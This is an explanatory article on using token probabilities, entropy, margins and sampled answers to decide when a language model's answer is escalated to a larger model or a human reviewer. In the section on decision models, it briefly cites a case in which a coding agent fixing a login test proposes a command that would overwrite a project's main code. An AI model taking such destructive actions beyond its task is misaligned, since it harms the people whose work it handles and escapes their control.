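# Using token-level uncertainty to decide when a language model's answer needs further checking

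## What does it mean for a model to escalate when it is unsure?

In work on language models, escalation means sending an answer to a further check that takes more resources, such as a larger model or a person, instead of accepting it. Many papers call this "deferral". Checking every answer this way would be wasteful, since even a small model gets many questions right on its own, so the system needs a way to pick out, with little extra computation, the answers that are likely to be wrong. A language model already computes how probable each possible next word is before writing one, and those probabilities carry some information about whether the answer is right.

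### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. English tokens are mostly whole words, but tokenizers split words in other languages into smaller pieces. A German example in the book has 12 words and 27 tokens.

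For every token in its vocabulary the network produces a raw score, the logit. Logits can be positive or negative and add up to nothing in particular. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

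In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives the next token a probability of 0.44 of being "all", 0.33 of being "the", 0.15 of being "your" and 0.08 of being "that". The system picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The system generates a whole answer this way, one token at a time, with new probabilities at each step.

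Programmers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability or "logprob". The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative, so a log-probability close to zero means a likely token. They use logarithms mostly for convenience. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes unmanageably small, whereas log-probabilities can be added. In the example, "all" has a log-probability of −0.82 and "the" after it has −0.26. They sum to −1.08, which converts back to a probability of 0.34 for the pair.

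Commercial providers that expose token log-probabilities return them for only some of the possible tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe the company has since archived, describes an interface that returns the log-probability of each generated token and of up to five of the most likely tokens at that position. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes a similar setting that goes up to 20.

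Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when the prompt allows only a few answers, because the probabilities of the next token are then approximately the probabilities of the answers. In a teaching example from Stanford University, the model continues the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and the options considered are "positive" and "negative". OpenAI had GPT-4o mini sort headlines into technology, politics, sports and art. For a headline about a new smartphone, the model gave "Technology" a probability that rounds to 100%. For one about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it gave "Art" 97.23% and "Sports", the next most likely, 1.39%.

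### The escalation procedure

The model answers the question, and a program computes a confidence score from the token probabilities. The program then compares the score with a preset threshold, accepts answers at or above it, and sends the rest for further checking.

Together AI, a company that hosts models, gives a small example of escalation in its documentation. A model labels e-mails, and the program checks the probability the model assigned to each label. If the probability is below 0.85, the program sends the e-mail to a larger model. In this example, clear e-mails typically score about 0.99, and ambiguous ones often score between 0.5 and 0.7.

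The score in that example is the top probability, which is the probability of the most likely option. Other scores use the margin (the gap between the two most likely options) or the entropy (how widely the probability spreads over all the options). A system can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree, or ask the model whether its own answer is right and use the probability of "True", which is called self-verification. These last two methods need extra runs of the model, while the top probability is available as soon as the model answers.

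An escalated answer can be handled in several ways. The same model can try again with more room to reason. A larger model can answer the question afresh, and a setup that backs a cheap model with a costlier one is called a cascade. A verifier can test the answer without necessarily producing a new one. The verifier could be a program that runs the model's code or a second model trained to grade answers. The system can also search for relevant documents. Or a person can review the answer, as OpenAI suggests for headlines that fall below the threshold.

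A system can decide to escalate before the answer is complete. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, distinguish cascades from routers that choose a model from the question alone, before any model has run. Such a router avoids running the small model on questions it sends to the large one, while a cascade always runs the small model first and can use its output to decide whether to escalate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a system that monitors the token probabilities as a small model writes, and hands over to a stronger model part-way through if success starts to look unlikely.

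Escalating low-scoring answers misses some errors, because some wrong answers get high scores. In one test, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a short article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asked whether the article had enough information to fully answer which concepts she developed with Charles Babbage. The recipe lists that question as only partly covered by the article, but the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%, too high for any sensible threshold to catch.

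### Where the idea comes from

Engineers studied this problem long before language models, calling it the reject option. In 1970 C. K. Chow published the best possible rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify a case, along with a general relation between its error rate and its rejection rate. (*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow.) Chow's rule is to reject a case when the probability of its likeliest class falls below a threshold, which depends on how undesirable a rejection is relative to an error. Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections, and the error-reject curve shows this tradeoff. Lecture slides from the University of Naples, *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, mention that a rejected case may go to another system or a human supervisor, which amounts to escalation.

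*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes these systems as a predictor joined to a rejector. A rejector that uses only the input can reject it without running the predictor, but it cannot detect signs of error in the predictor's output. A rejector that uses the output can detect those signs, but it is only as good as the confidence score it receives. Thresholds on token probabilities are an example of the second design.

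The same survey distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the input does not settle the answer or the model has learned the relation badly, from novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. Class probabilities help with ambiguity but do not directly measure novelty, because they only compare the possible answers to the case at hand. A classifier may strongly prefer one answer even in a region where it has seen no data. A score computed from an answer's tokens probably has the same limitation.

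The usual scores came to language models from active learning, which is about choosing the examples that a person should label for training. In 1994 Lewis and Gale proposed uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, which means labeling the examples about which the current classifier is least certain. Much like anyone building a cascade, they didn't have the right labels to hand, so they had to use the classifier itself to guess where it was wrong. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) lists the three typical versions and credits least confidence (one minus the top probability) to Culotta and McCallum in 2005, the margin to Scheffer and colleagues in 2001, and entropy to Shannon's work of 1948. In escalation, the further check settles the one question that prompted it, rather than improving the next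 version of the model as a person's label does in active learning.

### Ranking and calibration

A score that ranks answers well isn't necessarily calibrated, or vice versa. A score ranks well if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones. It is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right.

A score is useful for escalation if it separates right answers from wrong ones, and it can be well calibrated without doing so. If a model gets 70% of its questions right and every answer gets a score of 0.7, the scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for escalation because they are all the same. If every right answer instead scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the wrong answers' scores are far too high as probabilities, but escalating the answers that score below 0.985 would catch every error and nothing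 else.

For escalation, ranking is usually the more important of these. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a threshold often works well enough as long as the scores put the cases in the right order. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that even Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities, because with a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts the answer whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

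Calibration matters when the threshold comes from a formula. A cut-off of 0.8 calculated by weighing errors against extra checks relies on answers scored 0.8 being correct 80% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Trying out thresholds on a few hundred questions with known answers and counting the errors can avoid much of this problem.

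### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets three wrong. The table lists the answers from most to least confident, with made-up top probabilities. The last two columns show the coverage and selective risk if the system accepts every answer down to that row and escalates the rest. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

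| Answer | Top probability | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.96 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.94 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.92 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.90 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.75 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.70 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

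The standard measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose ten answers are ranked from highest score to lowest, and the wrong ones are in 4th, 8th and 10th place. The seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. Three right answers rank above the wrong answer in 4th place, six above the one in 8th and all seven above the one in 10th, so 16 pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

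A threshold of 0.85 escalates the last three answers. Two of them are wrong, so the system catches two of the three errors, and selective risk falls from 30% to 14% (one error in the seven remaining answers). The 9th answer is correct, so checking it brings no gain. Escalating three answers at random would leave selective risk at 30% on average, so the improvement comes from the ranking. The system misses the error in the 4th answer, which scores 0.96, and catching it too would mean escalating seven of the ten answers.

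The 14% error rate covers only the accepted answers. If the further check corrects both errors and leaves the 9th answer unchanged, the whole system makes one error in ten. If it gets the same two questions wrong again, the system still makes three errors after three further checks.

Because the best threshold varies from one use to another, researchers often summarise the whole curve of selective risk against coverage by the area under it, the AURC, where lower is better. A simple version takes the average of the last column, which is 0.15 here. Had the three errors been in the last three places it would have been 0.06, and a random order would give 0.30 on average. (The abbreviation has a rival meaning. Hendrickx and colleagues use AURC for the area under a curve of accuracy against rejection rate, where higher is better.)

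Neither AUROC nor AURC shows how well a particular threshold will work. If the three errors move to 6th, 7th and 9th place, AUROC stays at 16/21 and AURC improves to 0.13, because the most confident answers are now all correct. But escalating the last three answers now catches only one error and leaves two among the seven accepted. That is a selective risk of 29%, barely better than the 30% expected from escalating three answers at random. It helps to look at the risk-coverage curve near the coverage one intends to use.

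Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration by sorting answers into bins by score, then averaging the gaps between each bin's average score and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. With the original ten answers and two bins, the top seven answers have an average score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.86, while the bottom three have an average score of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.33. The scores exceed accuracy by 0.09 in the top bin and 0.35 in the bottom one. Weighting these gaps by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an ECE of 0.17.

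This miscalibration is easy to correct on paper. Subtracting 0.09 from each of the top seven scores and 0.35 from each of the bottom three brings ECE down to almost zero. The order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC is still 0.76 and the same three answers are still the least confident. But the old threshold of 0.85 would now escalate five answers, because two of the correct ones have dropped below it. Recalibrating a score does not improve its ranking, and the threshold has to be set again afterwards.

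AUROC also depends on what the score is meant to detect, which in the example is wrong answers. Pishehvar and colleagues distinguish this target from a stricter one that counts a question only if the small model gets it wrong and the large model gets it right. The small model's probabilities bear directly on whether its answer is wrong, but they are linked to the large model's success only indirectly, mainly because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. A question that both models get wrong counts under the first target, even though calling the large model doesn't fix the answer.

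## How are entropy and margin computed for a single answer?

Suppose a question has K options and the model answers with a single token, such as an option's letter. Each option then has a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. In descending order, they are p₁, p₂, …, p_K.

The top probability is p₁, and the margin is p₁ − p₂, or ln p₁ − ln p₂ if the program works with log-probabilities. Entropy uses all the options:

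H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K options are equally likely. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. High entropy means doubt, unlike the other two scores, top probability and margin, which are high when the model is confident.

The maximum entropy depends on the number of options, K, so raw entropies are hard to compare across questions with different numbers of options. An entropy of 0.69 nats is the maximum for two options but half the maximum for four. Dividing by ln K gives normalised entropy, which always lies between 0 and 1. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) subtracts normalised entropy from one so that a higher number means more confidence, as with the other scores.

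### Why the scores can disagree

When there are only two options, all the scores rank answers by uncertainty in the same order, and any threshold on one score has an exact equivalent on the others. This is because the second probability is 1 − p₁, so the margin is 2p₁ − 1, and both the margin and the entropy depend only on p₁. For example, if p₁ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the margin falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.67 nats.

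With three or more options they can disagree. Suppose a model answers a history question and a physics question, each with four options, and gives the options these probabilities:

| Score | History: 0.50, 0.45, 0.03, 0.02 | Physics: 0.60, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 | Less certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.60 | history |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.46 | history |
| Margin in log-probability | 0.11 | 1.46 | history |
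| Entropy in nats | 0.89 | 1.11 | physics |
| Normalised entropy | 0.64 | 0.80 | physics |

If the system can escalate only one of the two answers, it will choose the history answer when ranking by margin and the physics answer when ranking by entropy. The model splits nearly all the probability on the history question about evenly between two options. On the physics question, one option is well ahead, but the other three still have some probability. The margin depends only on the top two options, whereas entropy depends on all four, so the probability spread across the three weaker physics options raises it considerably.

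The top probability and the margin lead to the same conclusion here, but they don't always. A chemistry answer with probabilities of 0.45, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17 has a lower top probability than the history answer, which suggests it is less certain. But its margin of 0.25 is five times as wide, which suggests it is more certain.

If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the top probability would be the right score for finding wrong answers. The history answer would be wrong half the time and the physics answer 40% of the time, so the history answer should be escalated first, even though the physics answer has higher entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is across all the possible answers, which isn't quite the same as the chance that the most likely one is wrong. But language models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so any of the three scores could work best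 on a given task, and finding out which requires testing them on questions with known answers.

### Scoring the letter or the full text

In practice, some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't answer options. The model might give the four letters 0.30, 0.27, 0.018 and 0.012, and the other 0.40 to words such as "The" that would begin a sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.60, gives the history distribution above. This raises the margin from 0.03 to 0.05, but the margin in log-probability stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The total is also useful to record. If it is small, the model was probably about to write something else, and the rescaled numbers don't show this.

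Reading the letters takes one run of the model, and every option is the same length. But the method relies on the model matching letters to options correctly, and a model that leans towards a particular letter will distort the scores. The alternative is to compute how likely the model is to write out the full text of each option. Phalod does this in two ways. One adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, and the other divides that sum by the number of tokens:

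s_sum = Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | question, earlier tokens)

s_avg = s_sum / L

Here tⱼ is the j-th token of the option and L is the option's length in tokens. A softmax then turns the options' scores into probabilities, and the program can use these to compute the top probability, margin and entropy as before.

Ranking options by the sum of their token log-probabilities can give a different answer from ranking them by the average. Suppose the question is which city lies on the Tagus, and the options are "Lisbon" and "Rio de Janeiro". "Lisbon" is one token with a log-probability of −1.0. "Rio" has −2.5, but once the model has written "Rio", the next two tokens are nearly certain, at −0.05 each. The sums are −1.0 for Lisbon and −2.6 for Rio de Janeiro, so Lisbon ranks first. Averaging gives −1.0 and −0.87, which puts Rio de Janeiro first even though the model is about five times as likely to write "Lisbon".

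The confidence scores after the softmax also differ, with the summed scores giving Lisbon 0.83 and the averaged scores giving Rio de Janeiro 0.53. The 0.83 is Lisbon's share of the probability that the model gives to the two texts. The 0.53 isn't a share of that kind, because exponentiating an average log-probability gives the geometric mean probability per token, not the probability of a text the model might write. Averaging also tends to bring the options' scores closer together, so summed and averaged scores need different thresholds.

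Both methods treat long and short options unequally. Every extra token lowers the sum, so a correct ten-word answer can score lower than a wrong two-word one. Averaging removes that penalty but favours options with predictable endings, as in the Rio example. Phalod used the average as the main baseline because it is a common way to compare options of different lengths, though the sum often did better in the tests. Phalod also evaluated each method's confidence against the answer that method chose, which is necessary when the methods choose different answers. As a result, two AUROC figures from the same model and questions may describe different sets of right and wrong answers.

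When the model writes a short answer freely, there are no other options to compare it with, but the program can still average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reverses the sign of this average so that a higher value means more risk, and calls the result the mean negative log-likelihood. Computing it requires no further run of the model.

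### Spelling, temperature and short lists

A model can write the same answer in several ways. "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space before it are usually different tokens, each with its own probability. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to "True", 0.38 to the version with a space and 0.02 to "False". Treating these as three answers gives a margin of 0.22 and an entropy of 0.75 nats, which suggests substantial uncertainty about the answer. Adding the probabilities of the two versions of "True" gives 0.98 against 0.02, with a margin of 0.96 and an entropy of 0.10 nats, so most of the entropy in the first calculation came from the choice between those versions.

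Phalod's version of self-verification deals with this directly. The program adds up the probability of the common spellings of "True", does the same for "False", and takes the share that went to "True":

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

The prompt ends with a space after "Answer:", to make the form of the next token more predictable.

Temperature is a setting that divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. The most likely option stays the same, but all the probabilities change, so a threshold chosen at one temperature isn't valid at another. With more than two options, temperature can also change which of two answers looks less certain. At T = 0.5, the history probabilities become roughly 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, and the physics probabilities 0.87, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.04. The history answer now has the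 higher entropy, at 0.71 nats compared with 0.53 for physics, although it had the lower entropy at T = 1.

Changing the temperature does not reorder answers ranked by their margin in log-probability, because it divides every margin by the same T. It can reorder answers ranked by the other scores, because it acts on each question's logits rather than on the finished score. This matters when a developer uses temperature to improve calibration. Phalod did so by setting aside 20% of the questions (at least 50) for each model and test, and choosing the temperature that made the correct options most probable on average. Developers also need to know whether an interface reports probabilities from before or after it applies the temperature setting.

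Interfaces that return only the most likely tokens cause a different distortion. Suppose one returns just the top two probabilities for the history question, 0.50 and 0.45. The program can still compute the margin exactly, but not the entropy, because the distribution of the remaining 0.05 is unknown. The entropy is 0.86 nats if one token has all of it and 1.43 if it is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Leaving out the missing part gives 0.71, and rescaling the two listed probabilities to add up to 1 gives 0.69. Any of these conventions might work, but the program has to use the same one to set the threshold and to apply it.

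A list of five or even twenty tokens can also leave out an option or one of its spellings. The missing token can't be more likely than the last one on the list, which limits the error. If the interface returns the probability of only the token the model chose, the program can't compute the exact margin but can sometimes compute a useful lower bound. For example, if the chosen token has a probability of 0.60, the next most likely token has at most 0.40, so the margin is at least 0.20.

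### Asking the same question several times

Sampled-answer entropy is calculated from repeated answers, not token probabilities. The system runs the same question several times at a temperature above zero, counts how often each final answer appears, and applies the entropy formula to the shares. If ten runs give "Paris" six times, "Lyon" three times and "Marseille" once, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90 nats.

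Counting each distinct string as a different answer overstates the entropy when only the wording varies. Ten runs might give "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The city of Paris" three times. The entropy over these strings is 1.09 nats, although all ten give the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used to detect false answers in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. The three versions of "Paris" form one group, so the entropy is zero.

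These scores measure something different from answer-token entropy, despite the similar names. The difference is clearest when the model reasons before answering. Suppose a question has two options, and the model's reasoning leads to each option in half of the runs. At the end of each run, the model assigns its conclusion a probability of 0.99. The answer-token entropy is then only 0.06 nats in every run, because the reasoning has already settled the answer. The sampled-answer entropy across many runs is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options.

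Answer-token entropy measures how uncertain the model is of its answer given the reasoning it has just written. Sampled-answer entropy also reflects how much the answer depends on which line of reasoning the model followed. At the same temperature, the entropy over many runs equals the average answer-token entropy plus a term for that dependence, so it can't be lower than the average. The two are equal if the model answers immediately with a single letter, because repeated runs then draw from the distribution the program could have read directly. In that case sampling takes more compute and gives a rougher estimate.

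The estimate can be rough. If the model gives a different answer 5% of the time, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be zero. Even if the model always gives the same answer, that answer can be wrong. When Phillips and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on trivia questions, a large share of its answers had semantic entropy close to zero, and some of those were wrong.

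To avoid the extra runs, Phillips and colleagues also tested a semantic entropy probe, a small linear classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations for a question whether its semantic entropy would be high. Training the probe still requires repeated sampling, but using it doesn't.

### Which commercial models return log-probabilities?

Whether a developer can compute the token-based scores depends on both the provider and the model. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI's *Changelog* says that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, doesn't support them. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't let developers set a custom temperature or turn off reasoning. Google and Together AI document log-probabilities for some of their models.

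With a model such as GPT-6 Astra, developers can't compute the top probability, margin or answer-token entropy, or read the probability of "True" for self-verification. They can still ask a question several times and compare the answers, since that needs only the text, but they must use the default temperature. They can also ask the model several times whether its answer is right and count the replies, though this is slower and coarser than reading the probability.

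Models with open weights have none of these limits, because whoever runs the model can read every logit. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) uses Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and blocks every token except the letters A to E. This gives the program a probability for each of the five options. Tahir warns that without further training, these probabilities probably reflect the model's confidence in the next token rather than the chance that the answer is correct.

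### Decision models

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. The company calls it a "System One" model, after Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking, but Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers "decision model". A developer sends Jev a text or a record, along with questions, which can be of three kinds. For a yes-or-no question, Jev returns the probability that a statement is true. For a choice question, it returns a probability for each option the developer lists. For a score question, it rates the text on a scale whose levels the developer has described.

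Other companies followed within weeks. By 20 October, *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) had compared Jev with products from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. OpenAI released its product, the Decisions API, in beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model than GPT-6 Astra, and accepts images as well as text. It offers the same three kinds of question as Jev, called predicate, choice and score.

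According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the file-storage company Box already uses the Decisions API to classify business documents and sends the lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. In Box's test on 30 insurance certificates, the API chose where to send each document about five times as fast as OpenAI's ordinary interface, with the same accuracy.

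TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's design. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, sent the model 10,000 requests and inferred a likely design from its response times and other behaviour. In this account, which Hume admits is speculative, Jev processes the input as an ordinary language model would but stops before generating any text. A small added component then converts the model's internal representation into one probability per option. TypeSafe trains these probabilities against actual outcomes, whereas an ordinary model's token probabilities come from learning to predict text.

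This removes the trouble with spellings and short lists, because each option has exactly one probability and the response includes them all. But the response can also contain a separate number called "confidence", which is easy to mistake for the top probability. In an example from *Cortex AI Functions*, the data company Snowflake's documentation for its own decision model, the model classifies a document as an invoice with a probability of 0.996 and a confidence of 0.976. The confidence is exactly one minus the normalised entropy of the three options' probabilities. With a threshold of 0.98, the system would accept the document if it used the probability but escalate it if it used the confidence. Snowflake warns that the two are not interchangeable.

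Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an independent guide, records a case where the margin is almost zero. A coding agent assigned to fix a login test proposed a command that would overwrite the main copy of a project's code. Jev had to choose between running the command, asking a person and blocking it. It gave "ask" 0.50 and "block" 0.49, which leaves about 0.01 for "run". The margin is only 0.01, which suggests high uncertainty, but 99% of the probability is on options that stop the command from running unattended. For many purposes, that is the decision that matters. Adding up the options that lead to the same action before computing the margin, as with the spellings of "True", would give a margin of about 0.98.

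The probabilities aren't necessarily calibrated, even though TypeSafe trains Jev for calibration. Lin (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, had Jev judge whether documents were relevant to search queries. In one test collection, human assessors had marked only 66% of the query-document pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 as relevant. A two-parameter correction fitted on about 2,300 pairs from another collection removed much of the error. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, describes a more general problem. Two companies might define spam the same way but receive different mixtures of mail. Jev would give the same message the same probability at both companies, and that probability can't match the actual frequency of spam at both. Molas recommends treating the outputs as scores and recalibrating them on your own labelled examples.

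A decision model can also score answers from a model that doesn't return log-probabilities. In Saha's comparison, each decision model estimated the probability that a log from an apartment-leasing agent contained an error. A developer could similarly send GPT-6 Astra's answer to the Decisions API with the statement that the answer is correct. The result would be a second model's judgement of the answer, which could be confident where GPT-6 Astra was unsure.

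## How are the scores of many tokens used in a long answer?

A single-letter answer gives the program one probability distribution to score. A fifty-token answer gives it fifty, many of which reflect choices of grammar or wording that have little to do with whether the answer is right. A system can pool the token scores into one number once the answer is complete, then accept or escalate the whole answer. Alternatively, it can bring in a larger model while the answer is still being written, only for the tokens or short passages where the original model is uncertain.

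### Sums, averages and minimums

Suppose a model writes three answers with these token probabilities:

| Answer | Sum of log-probabilities | Average log-probability | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 tokens at 0.9 | −0.53 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| B: 50 tokens at 0.98 | −1.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| C: 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.2 | −2.10 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

Every token in B is more probable than any token in A, but B has the lower sum because it has ten times as many tokens. A has the lower average. If a system can escalate only one of these two answers, it will choose B when it uses the sum and A when it uses the average.

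The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, which is 0.59 for A and 0.36 for B. This is a reasonable argument for using it, since it seems equivalent to the top probability of a one-letter answer. But some of the 0.64 that the model did not assign to B may have gone to other wordings of the same answer, as with the spellings of "True", and longer texts have more possible wordings.

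In C, the token at 0.2 might be the year in a sentence about a treaty, and so the only token that matters. It barely affects the average, which is −0.04, about what fifty tokens at 0.96 would give. The average makes C look more certain than A, but the minimum singles C out as uncertain.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes the same weakness in averaging token entropies. Every token counts equally, so uncertainty between two acceptable phrasings raises the average as much as the same amount of uncertainty about the answer.

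The minimum doesn't solve that problem, since an unusual adjective can have a probability of 0.2 just as a doubtful year can. The minimum also tends to fall as answers get longer. If wording alone gives each token a 2% chance of falling below 0.2, about 10% of five-token answers will contain such a token, but 64% of fifty-token answers will. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the five least probable tokens of a reasoning step, a compromise that gives a single outlier less influence. It uses them to choose which of the model's internal states to examine, but the same idea would work for a confidence score.

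A score's name doesn't always make clear how the score combines token values. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026), "Least Confidence" and "Max Probability" both start from one minus the top probability of each token. "Least Confidence" averages these values over a statement, while "Max Probability" takes the highest, so the two can rank the same statements quite differently.

### Quantiles and a learned rule

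Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (*Language Model Cascades*, 2024) began the systematic study of this problem for cascades. They used FLAN-T5, a family of open models from Google, with the Base model answering first and the Large model as the further check. Besides the sum and the average, they tried quantiles of the token probabilities. The 0 quantile is the minimum. About 80% of the token probabilities are at or below the 0.8 quantile, so it is low only when the model is unsure of most of the answer.

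To compare the scores, they escalated a growing share of the questions, starting with the least confident answers, and plotted the cascade's quality at each share. The area under this curve summarises the result for each score. The table shows how much each score raised or lowered the area relative to escalating questions at random, on five of the 17 datasets. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

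| Dataset | Sum | Average | Minimum | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| MNLI | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| TyDiQA (questions in Swahili) | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| French to English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |
| German to French translation | 0.0% | +0.5% | +0.3% | +2.8% | +3.6% |

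No fixed quantile works on every dataset. The 0.8 quantile is the best of the simple scores on MNLI and the worst on the Swahili questions, where it does worse than chance.

In French to English translation, Gupta and colleagues found that summing the token scores mostly escalated long outputs, whereas averaging them overcorrected and mostly escalated short ones. An ideal rule, based on how much better the large model's translation would be, also favoured long outputs, but less strongly than the sum did. Some of the long outputs were bad because the small model had started repeating itself. For example, one translation ended with "a little bit a little bit".

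The minimum caught many of these repetitions, along with the question marks the model wrote in place of characters it could not produce. The 0.8 quantile flagged short outputs such as "Obama lays out his reform plan". The model's token probabilities tended to rise as a translation went on, so a short text consisted mostly of the uncertain early tokens. This also helps explain why the average is biased against short answers.

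Because different quantiles detect different faults, Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine them with the sum and the average. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the network learned to predict whether the large model would be right where the small one was wrong. Training it requires running both models on questions with known answers, but once trained, it needs only the small model's token probabilities.

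The learned rule was the most consistent of these methods. It beat the sum on nine of the 17 datasets and the average on twelve, and came first or tied for first on ten. It was sometimes well behind the best method, though. On the Swahili questions, for example, it improved on random escalation by about half as much as the plain sum did. Adding internal representations from both models helped further, especially on classification, but this requires running part of the large model on every question.

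### Do newer cascades still need a learned rule?

FLAN-T5 models are old and weak by current standards. On TriviaQA, the cascades in the table above answered fewer than a tenth of the questions correctly on average. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) compared pooled scores using eight newer models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2.7. For each score, Bouchard chose the best two-model cascade at each budget and measured its gain in accuracy over the best single model within that budget.

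On TriviaQA, the lowest token probability gave a gain of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the average log-probability. With FLAN-T5, however, the lowest token probability did worse than random escalation. One possible reason is that when the large model also fails on most hard questions, detecting them accurately just sends it questions it can't answer.

The average did better than the minimum on tasks with longer answers. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the average gained 2.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the minimum. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it gained 6.6 points, compared with 5.8. A long solution probably contains several improbable but harmless tokens, such as a variable name, and any one of them can determine the minimum.

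A learned rule resembling that of Gupta and colleagues did slightly better than both the average and the minimum on TriviaQA (6.6) and MATH (3.0), but worse than the average on LiveCodeBench (6.5). With these models, the choice of pooling method changed the gain by less than a point in each of these cases, far less than the gain from using a cascade. A developer with few labelled examples therefore loses little by starting with a simple score, though both are worth trying.

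### Is length a bias or a clue?

Dividing a score by the number of tokens does not make it independent of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how uncertainty scores changed with length in three open models. For translations by Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty based on the probability of the whole text rose steeply with length. Perplexity (which rises as the average log-probability falls) and average token entropy both fell with length, though more gently. Translation quality hardly varied with length, so errors did not explain most of these trends.

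Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the length, and subtract the prediction:

corrected score = score − (a × length + b)

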